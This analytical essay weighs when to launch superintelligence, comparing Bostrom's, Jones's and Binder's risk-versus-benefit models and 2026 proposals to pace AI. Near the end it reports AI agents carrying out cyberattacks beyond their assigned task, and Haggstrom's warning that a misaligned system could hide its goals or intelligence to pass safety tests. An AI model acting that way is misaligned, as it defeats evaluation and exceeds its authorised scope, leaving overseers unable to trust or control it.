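Extinction is also a smaller loss on this view, because it takes away only the rest of present lives. In section IV of his 2003 paper, Bostrom supposed that nobody now alive would survive to use the resources of space. About six billion people would then each lose some 40 years to extinction, a loss he thought comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He then allowed for some chance that a breakthrough against ageing would let present people live long enough to share in those resources. They could miss that chance through a catastrophe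 or by dying a few years too soon, so they have reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

### The 97% result

Bostrom quantified this in 2026, starting with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.) He also assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's annual chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At a constant rate of 0.07%, the average person would live for roughly another 1,400 years.

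If the launch kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy after deciding to launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 97%.

The general condition allows for any death rates and for a change in the quality of life. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly hazard of death without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> the hazard after a successful launch, and let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life in each case. A person with a constant hazard m lives 1/m years on average, so the two options are worth:

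- Never launch: q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>
- Launch now: (1 − x) × q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>

Launching is better if x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>). If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The table applies the formula to other cases (own arithmetic).

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Break-even risk, same quality of life | Break-even risk, life twice as good |
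|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% | 56% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

A gamble can have a good average outcome and still look bad to the people taking it. Launching with a 90% risk that everyone dies at once still gives each person an expected 140 years, more than three times what they have now.

Discounting greatly lowers the break-even risk in Bostrom's case, because most of the benefit is years that people would live centuries from now, and discounting shrinks those far more than the 40 years at stake. Adding a discount rate to both hazards lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 61% at 1.5% a year and to 44% at 3% (own arithmetic). If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk at 3% would be 72%. Discounting cancels out in a now-or-never choice where the technology raises welfare at once and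 forever.

People may also value the thousandth extra year less than the first. For his later calculations, Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26 for life-years, a typical figure in health economics. If each lifespan were certain, someone with this γ would accept at most a 40% chance of death to double their remaining life, but a 93% chance to live 1,400 years. With a γ of 0.9, the same person would accept only a 30% chance of death for the 1,400 years (own arithmetic).

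### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed. He compares AI development instead to a heart bypass for a patient who has only several months to live without it, but may gain many years of better health from it. He thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because old age and disease will kill nearly all of them within a few decades. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

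The two comparisons differ in what a survivor gains, not in the odds. Roulette is foolish because the player wins nothing by surviving, whereas a patient who survives is cured. If a person with 40 years left would gain 1,400 years by surviving one pull of the trigger, playing with one bullet in six chambers would give an expected 1,167 years, and even playing with five bullets would give 233. To decide which comparison fits, people need to know how much a successful launch would give them and how soon they will die without it.

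Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this arithmetic and still oppose the launch, because at a 99% risk of extinction it gives an expected 14 years of life, compared with 40 without it. Bostrom adds that x is the chance that everyone dies, and a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, might leave many people alive. He therefore thinks the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than 97%.

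The surgery comparison has weak points. A surgeon can tell a patient how often similar operations have failed, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. A failed operation also leaves everyone else alive, including the patient's children. Bostrom leaves aside the loss of later generations, but many patients would care about it.

### When to stop using a dangerous source of growth

Bostrom's result comes mainly from longer lives. The economist Jones starts instead with a technology that only makes people richer, and asks how long they should use it if every year of use might kill them all.

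In his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a hazard of extinction δ for each year of use. People choose the number of years, T, after which growth stops. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. If N people start with consumption c<sub>0</sub>, the expected value is:

e<sup>−δT</sup> × N × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>)/ρ

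u(c) is the welfare a person gets in a year from consuming c, with death set at zero. N and ρ multiply the value of every option equally, so they don't affect the best choice of T. A longer future would increase the gain and the loss by the same proportion.

One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly welfare, where u′(c) is the benefit of one extra unit of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing all welfare, an expected loss of δ × u(c). People should stop when the gain and loss are equal:

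u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 for the United States. He bases this on a value of $250,000 per year of life, which he gets by dividing a $10 million value of a statistical life by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year with a 1% yearly hazard. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing life, which is worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6% of consumption, so people should continue. At a 2% hazard, the expected loss is 12%, so they should stop immediately. They should never start if the hazard is about 1.7% or higher.

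In the 1% case, people should keep going until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, applied here to consumption rather than to life-years. If γ is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption (log utility). The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches 10 only when people are about 55 times richer. If γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when they are 57% richer.

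| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Someone with log utility should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards, about the gap between the United States and the poorest countries. But if the yearly hazard is 2% instead of 1%, the same person shouldn't use AI at all. Jones says he made up both hazards for illustration, and thinks both are well within the range of real uncertainty. Because a one-percentage-point rise in the hazard can change the optimal choice from 40 years of use to none, the model can't settle whether to go ahead, though it does identify which numbers matter.

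### One gamble for wealth or for longer life

In Jones's richer model, AI poses a single risk at launch, followed by permanent benefits. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The discount rate minus the birth rate is 1%. The same settings also describe a total that counts only people now alive, who discount their own later welfare by 1% a year.

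With γ = 2, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. It is worth 6 today, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Adding up each person's discounted welfare gives the following totals (own arithmetic from Jones's formula):

- No AI: 325
- AI with 10% growth: 341.7
- AI with infinite consumption: 350
- AI with 10% growth and half the death rate: 458

The break-even risk is one minus the total without AI divided by the total with it. It is 4.9% for 10% growth (1 − 325/341.7), 7.1% for infinite consumption, and 29% for growth with half the death rate. Jones's results for other values of γ follow.

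| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little when γ is 2 because a year of life today already provides six sevenths of the maximum possible welfare, and ordinary growth will close much of the remaining gap. An extra year of life, by contrast, adds a whole year's welfare. Halving the death rate while growth stays at 2% would justify a risk of about 26%, so faster growth adds only the last three percentage points. Jones also points out that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are in the same units. A person cares only about the total chance of dying, and will accept more risk from AI if it reduces their risk from cancer and heart disease by at least as much.

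Unlike Bostrom, Jones doesn't apply γ to years of life, so in his model the hundredth year is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting and growth. If the model also included diminishing returns to years of life, the figures in the last two columns would be lower.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of experts whose median estimate of the risk from AI was 5%. At that level of risk, someone with γ = 2 would narrowly reject the gamble for 10% growth alone, but would accept it by a large margin if AI also halved the death rate.

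The economist Philip Trammell has objected that new products may raise the ceiling on welfare, since even unlimited wealth couldn't buy antibiotics or a telephone a thousand years ago. If AI immediately delivered unlimited wealth and also doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, with no change in the death rate, the break-even risk would rise from 7% to 54% (own arithmetic). Removing the ceiling entirely gives results that are hard to believe. With log utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and considers that view consistent with many economists' use of a γ above 1.

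### Lower discount rates and the published figures

Discounting later welfare less lowers the break-even risk for gambles on wealth but raises it for gambles on longer life. With γ = 2, if people now alive don't discount their own later welfare at all, their break-even risk for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 3.5%, because they have more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, removing the discount raises the break-even risk from 29% to 52%, because the extra years come late in life and now count in full (own arithmetic).

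In the 2023 working paper, Jones found a much stronger effect when he included later generations. With a discount rate 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate, infinite consumption alone justified a risk of only 3% at γ = 2, but infinite consumption with half the deaths justified 91%. Much of the rise comes from population growth, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He also gives an example without that effect, in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles total welfare, which justifies a 50% risk.

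The published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), poses the same question, but some of its results differ. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) summarizes them. With log utility, people should accept a 33% risk, as before. With a γ of 2 or 3, they should accept 2% or less for growth alone, compared with 4–5% in the working paper for γ = 2. In exchange for halving the death rate, they should accept about 25% even at γ = 3, and this remains true if the discount rate on later generations falls to zero. The summary omits the 91% result.

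Houlden (2024) explains the 25% figure in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. The revised model separates how much people discount their own later years from how much a government discounts the welfare of later generations. If people discount their own later years by 1% a year, a life with a 1% yearly death rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years, and a life with a 0.5% death rate is worth about 67. The first value is three quarters of the second, so a 25% chance of losing everything cancels the gain from the lower death rate. This holds however many generations benefit, because each gains in the same proportion.

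Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that anyone who thinks so should accept less risk.

### How much depends on radical life extension

Nobody has shown that superintelligence could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds for centuries. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out more exotic ways to survive, such as copying a mind onto a computer. His 20-year case partly answers doubters, since the 33% risk it would justify is still far above what most people would consider tolerable.

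The conclusion also holds if the medicine is unlikely to work. Suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance that a launch that doesn't kill everyone leads to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise people still live 40 more years. Their expected remaining life after such a launch is 176 years, so the break-even risk is 77%. If the chance is one in a hundred, the break-even risk is 25%. A delay in treatment matters even less. If the treatments took ten years to develop and reach people, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 96% (own arithmetic).

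These figures remain high because a small chance of an extremely long life dominates the average. They fall steeply for people who care much less about their later centuries. Someone with a γ of 0.9 for life-years, facing the same one-in-ten chance, would accept a risk of only 4%, compared with 56% at Bostrom's γ of 0.26. Readers can therefore reject the high figures without rejecting the person-affecting view if they doubt both that life extension will work and that a thousand more years would be worth much.

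### A case for rushing?

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He ends with the practical advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment. Haggstrom's phrase, "full speed ahead", is a poor description of the paper because it leaves out this possible pause. But Bostrom's advice does favour haste during development, and Haggstrom's charge that rushing is abhorrent doesn't depend on whether developers pause for a few months at the end.

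The moral disagreement is over who counts, and including later generations can greatly lower the acceptable risk. Suppose that people now alive would gain 1,400 years of life each from a launch today, and that a thousand more generations of eight billion people would live 75 years each with or without it. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to about 1.8% if everyone counts equally (own arithmetic). This assumes that later generations gain nothing from the launch, which would be roughly true if they could have the technology from birth anyway. If the alternative were never launching, so that they went without the technology too, they would also have a reason to accept a high risk.

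The 97% figure is therefore an estimate of the risk that present people's survival could justify. It becomes a recommendation only when combined with a view about how much that survival matters. Critics can accept the calculation as one part of a wider moral view, which is how Bostrom apparently defended it on LessWrong, and still object if readers treat the figure alone as a recommendation.

### When a later launch is possible

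The most serious problem with these models is that almost nobody has to choose between now and never. If people can wait Δ years for a safe version, the break-even risk in Bostrom's model becomes (own arithmetic):

(1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>Δ</sup>) × (1 − m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>)

The formula has the same form as the break-even risk for the whole world, with the hazard of death in place of the discount rate. The term in the first brackets is the chance that a person dies during the wait. With 40 years left on average, the results are:

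| When a safe version would arrive | Break-even risk of launching now |
|---|---|
| In 1 year | 2.4% |
| In 5 years | 11% |
| In 10 years | 21% |
| In 50 years | 69% |
| Never | 97% |

For short waits, the actual death rate is a better guide than Bostrom's constant hazard. It gives a break-even risk of about 7% for a ten-year wait and 0.7% for a one-year wait. Both are far above the one in 100 million that the total view allows for a ten-year wait if the future lasts a billion years, but far below 97%.

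Jones's estimates of acceptable risk fall in the same way. With γ = 2 and a safe version ten years away, the acceptable risk drops from 4.9% to 1.6% for faster growth, and from 29% to 5.8% for faster growth combined with half the deaths (own arithmetic). Jones leaves delay out of his model, but acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't go any lower. His figures would then apply to whatever risk remains.

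Bostrom agrees that the question is usually when to launch, and most of his paper deals with timing as the risk falls. His go/no-go result is still a useful argument against a permanent ban, and against the view that a 10% or 25% chance of extinction could never be worth taking. It is much weaker evidence against a temporary pause.

Progress may also continue even if the AI is never launched. In Jones's model of AI use, growth ends when people switch the AI off, whereas Houlden lets consumption keep growing at 2% a year. This change shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in a case close to log utility, with 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly hazard. With γ = 2, using the AI at all isn't worthwhile at any discount rate below about 7% (own arithmetic).

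Houlden also models a six-month pause that reduces the yearly hazard of using AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming that AI raises growth to 30% a year. The pause raises welfare only when extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the hazard to 0.9%. Otherwise, the loss from delaying faster growth outweighs the benefit of added safety. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and typical losses are around 0.4%.

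Houlden then let people choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling exponentially while they waited. If it fell at a rate of 10% a year, a 5-year pause would bring it down from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. His original table suggested that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and people either discounted the future little or still valued extra wealth highly. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind that table. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in additional cases, so the original table is poor evidence against pausing. Houlden warns against taking any of his numbers too literally, and notes that a pause reduces the hazard only if someone does the safety work.

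### Paying to reduce the risk

People can also spend money on safety while development continues. In his 2025 work on spending, Jones compares AI with COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In response, people gave up about 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. Jones asks why we shouldn't spend at least as much on reducing the danger from AI if it is at least as dangerous.

Using the value of a statistical life gives a similar answer. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. The calculation places no value on later generations, but it assumes that the spending would eliminate the risk.

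Jones therefore models how much spending can reduce the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower it from 1% to 0.75%. Since he is unsure of all these numbers, he ran ten million simulations with different values, including risks between 0% and 2% and spending that ranged from useless to highly effective.

| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs in which the best spending is zero |
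|---|---|---|
| Only present people count, risk of 0–2% | 8% | 33% |
| A same-sized future population also counts | 18% | 15% |
| Only present people count, risk of 0–10% | 21% | 13% |

In a third of the baseline runs, the danger was too small or the spending too ineffective to justify any expense. The averages depend heavily on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has good data on how much a billion dollars of spending reduces the risk. He recommends spending far less, about a third of 1% of US GDP, or $100 billion. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research, since companies racing each other don't bear most of the risk they create.

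The spending model uses a γ of 2. In the working paper, the same value made a 4.9% risk acceptable when the alternative was never having AI. Someone who would accept that risk should still be willing to pay a great deal to reduce a 1% risk.

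## How long to wait while the risk is falling

Safety work usually reduces a launch risk gradually, so people have to choose among many possible launch dates. Another year of work makes the launch safer, but everyone spends that year facing the background risk. The best date is when one more year of waiting would do as much harm as good.

### Balancing launch risk against background risk

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, counts only the chance that humanity survives. Humanity has to avoid extinction from other causes until the launch, and then survive the launch itself. Suppose the chance of a safe launch is 90% this year and would be 91% next year. Waiting a year then raises that chance by about 1.1% in relative terms, so it is worthwhile if the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is lower than that.

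Now suppose safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining launch risk every year. After t years the risk is p = p<sub>0</sub>·e<sup>−rt</sup>, where p<sub>0</sub> is today's risk and r is the speed of safety progress. (For a fall of 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or 0.105.) If the yearly background risk is λ, the best time to launch is when:

r × p/(1 − p) = λ, or p = λ/(λ + r)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch once the launch risk reaches 0.9%. Getting there from 20% takes 29 years. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, they should launch at 4.5%, after 14 years (own arithmetic). Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the background risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, people should eventually launch even a very dangerous technology, because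 waiting forever would mean certain extinction.

A government that worries mainly about its own survival will accept more risk. If it sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war, then by the same formula it should launch once the launch risk falls to 8.7%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger if the government would otherwise have waited for a much safer launch. For example, a technique that cuts the launch risk from 15% to 5% might lead such a government to launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk falls to 0.9%.

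### The best launch date for people alive today

Bostrom builds a similar model in which the background risk is ordinary death. As in his now-or-never calculation, people have a yearly hazard of death of m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Someone's expected remaining life, if the launch happens after t years, is:

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

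The term before the plus sign is the life they can expect before the launch. The rest is the chance that they live to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when its slope is zero, which happens when the launch risk has fallen to:

p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Solving for the time it takes to reach that level gives the best wait:

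t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

If t* comes out negative, the risk is already low enough and people should launch at once.

When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch level is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. At that level, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, while about 2% of the people who could have survived the launch would die waiting. The best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and just over nine years if it starts at 50%. Launching at any risk below 97% is better than never launching, but people who can wait should often do so until the risk is much lower.

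The eight months make little difference in themselves. Launching at 20% risk gives each person an expected 1,120 years of life, and waiting for the best date adds less than one more year (own arithmetic).

### Why very fast and very slow progress both shorten the wait

The table applies Bostrom's formula to different speeds of safety progress (own arithmetic).

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when the risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
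|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year lowers a 20% launch risk by 0.2 percentage points, but a person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is worthwhile, but most of the risk is gone after a year or so, and waiting longer adds little. When the risk starts at 20%, the longest worthwhile wait is a little over three years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 25% a year.

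In Bostrom's results, waiting decades is best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. He concludes that in most other cases the best delay is a single-digit number of years. That conclusion depends heavily on the 2.5% hazard of death.

### Discounting and better lives

Discounting can favour either a later or an earlier launch. If the technology only makes lives longer, discounting shrinks the distant benefit more than the loss from a failed launch, which favours waiting until the risk is lower. If the technology would also make life much better straight away, an impatient person loses a lot by postponing that improvement, so discounting favours an earlier launch.

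The table shows the risk at which people should launch if safety work removes 10% of it a year (own arithmetic from Bostrom's formulas).

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 18.9% | 24.7% |
| Ten times as good | 19.1% | 32.4% |

With a starting risk of 20%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years if life stays as good as it is now. If life would become twice as good, the same rate eliminates the wait. Even if life became infinitely good, no figure in the 3% column would exceed 34%.

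With Bostrom's γ of 0.26 for life-years, a 3% discount rate and a doubling in quality of life, I calculate that the best wait starting from a 20% risk is about one year instead of none.

### The death rate behind these results

A person who dies during the wait loses the whole 1,400 years, so how long people should wait depends largely on how many will die in the next few years. Replacing Bostrom's 2.5% hazard with the actual death rate of 0.76% a year lowers the launch level from 18.6% to 6.1%. If the risk starts at 20%, this change lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years.

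But a constant 0.76% implies that people have 132 years left on average, which is far too long because their risk of dying will rise as they age. A fairer test starts the risk at 0.76% and raises it steadily to about 1.4% after ten years and 2% after twenty, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years.

| Hazard of death before the launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% (Bostrom) | 8 months | 9 years |
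| Constant 0.76% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.76%, rising with age | 7 years | 13 years |

These waits assume no discounting and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year (own arithmetic). From a starting risk of 20%, the realistic hazard gives a wait about ten times as long as Bostrom's. In his formula the best launch date depends on the death rate at that date, so getting average lifespans right doesn't justify his figure. The 40 years matter only to someone who might never launch.

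The choice of hazard can also determine whether a given pause is a good idea. From a starting risk of 20%, a five-year pause would shorten expected lives by about 2% on Bostrom's hazard and lengthen them by nearly 6% on the rising hazard. The gap narrows for people who discount the future. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait is zero on Bostrom's figures and about two years on the realistic ones.

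Medical progress would justify an even longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, they might prefer to wait 50 years before launching it, since most of them would still be alive. He doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks the world is more likely to become deadlier around that time, for example through AI-designed biological weapons, which would be a reason to keep any pause short.

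### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work probably won't progress at a constant speed. Bostrom divides the wait into the period before a system capable of superintelligence exists and a deliberate pause between its completion and full release. Once researchers have the finished system, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work.

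He therefore expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for perhaps a year. Once the easiest problems are solved, he expects it to return to roughly its earlier pace for several years and then become very slow.

Suppose the launch risk is 20% when the system is finished, then falls by 70% a year for six months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. With no discounting and the death rate Bostrom uses, the best pause is 18 months, by which time the risk is 8%. A death rate of 0.76% gives the same best pause (own arithmetic). The calibration problem matters much less here because, at either death rate, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk stops falling quickly.

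The choice of hazard still matters if the risk starts higher. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 18 months on Bostrom's hazard. With a hazard of 0.76%, it is six and a half years, if the 5% phase lasts five years before progress slows to 2%.

If most safety progress comes after the system exists, that is also a reason to build it sooner. When Bostrom lets decision-makers speed up development as well as pause at the end, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to do both, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, development would normally take five years, and the best plan is to finish early enough to launch 1.3 years after the start.

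The plan depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than demonstrates. It also requires developers to be able to stop at the planned point, but a company that has raced to finish first may have rivals only months behind.

A system can also do damage before anyone releases it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* places the danger at the launch. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in a 2026 episode involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face. If a finished system is dangerous inside the laboratory, the pause before launch is itself risky, and it becomes more valuable to have better safety methods by the time the system is finished.

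### Learning before an irreversible step

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the launch risk at every date. Bostrom drops this assumption in a further model, where the risk when the system is finished is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test, so the tests are good at exposing very risky systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

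Even such a crude test can change the risk estimate a lot at the start. The average of the seven possible risks is 50%. After one pass the estimate falls to about 20%, and after one failure it rises to 80% (own arithmetic, leaving out any safety work between tests). The best plan is then to let the launch date depend on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and holding it back if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's cases the expected delay is short, usually a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous.

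This works only if developers act on bad results and the system behaves the same way in tests as it would after release. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its intelligence. Such a system could pass every test, so developers would learn much less from a string of passes than they do in the model.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied projects that permanently destroy a natural environment. If people will know more later and can't undo the project, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. A comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this value out.

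For example, suppose the launch risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, and a year of study would show which. In Bostrom's basic model, with the risk falling by 10% a year, people who do the study can launch straight afterwards if the risk was 1% and wait another six years if it was 39%. Because they can use the result to decide when to launch, they can expect 1,158 more years of life even after the year's delay, compared with 1,121 if they never find out (own arithmetic).

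The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to powerful new technologies in 2023. In their model, society learns over time whether a technology is harmful, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. Faster improvement can justify slower adoption if the damage the technology might do grows with its productivity. Their argument fits technologies that people can introduce one industry at a time, but it is less useful if nearly all the danger comes with a single launch.

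Deaths during the wait are irreversible too, so option value favours waiting only when launching would close off more than delaying does. On the total view, launching clearly would. For people alive now, it depends on how much they expect to learn by waiting and how soon, and a seriously ill person may die before a later launch.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Delay can also keep the world in danger for longer. In Bostrom's summary, Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to consumption, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth could shorten the dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it raises the risk for a while.

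Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later work includes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on spending. If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, a world that progresses faster goes through the same levels of risk but spends less time at each. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% yearly risk and lasts a century, the total risk is 63%. Passing through it in half the time reduces the total to 39% (own arithmetic).

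They conclude that slowing technology to protect long-term survival is misguided under that assumption. They think that faster progress, with good regulation, would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged. Speed doesn't affect the total risk when the danger comes from making each new technological advance.

But neither version describes a launch risk that falls because researchers have had more time to work. If the risk falls that way, doubling the speed of development would halve the time for safety work and make the launch more dangerous, unless safety research sped up as well. The growth argument is therefore strongest as a reason to speed up general prosperity and defences such as better vaccines. It is a weaker reason to speed up the technology whose launch people fear, unless that technology would end the dangerous stage.

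### How a pause could backfire

The timing formulas assume that people can freely choose the launch date. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. They include permanent abandonment of AI, a shift of work to less careful developers, and a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

A pause could also do harm if it is badly timed or designed. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly drafted rules could produce paperwork that slows useful products without making anyone safer. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is more secrecy and more interest in destructive uses.

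These arguments are as much for a better pause as against pausing at all. Most of them don't apply to a short halt late in development, which Bostrom prefers. He also considers rules that would permit a launch once a system met a safety standard. Such rules might be better than a ban in theory, but he thinks sensible standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

Weak enforcement of an international agreement invites cheating and accusations of cheating, which could lead to conflict, but strong enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus that could push the world towards totalitarianism. An agreement limited to large training runs at a few known sites would need less intrusive inspection, but smaller or hidden projects could continue.

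Some of the dangers come from the campaign. If warnings are ignored and no disaster follows, the people who gave them could lose credibility. Activists may become violent, AI companies may unite against safety researchers, and governments may conclude that the technology is important enough to race for. But Bostrom acknowledges that even a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research, since that is easier to concede than the campaign's demands. Anyone who warns about a rare disaster risks looking foolish if it doesn't happen, so that risk can't be a general reason for silence.

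Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so the length of the list is little evidence that a pause would fail. Suppose a two-year pause would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10% if it worked but raise it to 25% if it backfired. For people alive today, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of backfiring is below about 60% using the actual death rate, or about 40% using Bostrom's hazard (own arithmetic). A pause that is quite likely to fail can therefore still be worth trying if success would remove much of the danger and failure would add only a little. The tolerable chance of failure would be lower if failure could mean permanent abandonment of the technology or a world war.

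### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei also takes the harm from delay seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

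Amodei gave two reasons for changing his position. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress sharply, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents showed what a more capable system might do. He warned that powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

His plan has three steps, according to The Indian Express. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to their work. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on selling advanced chips to China.

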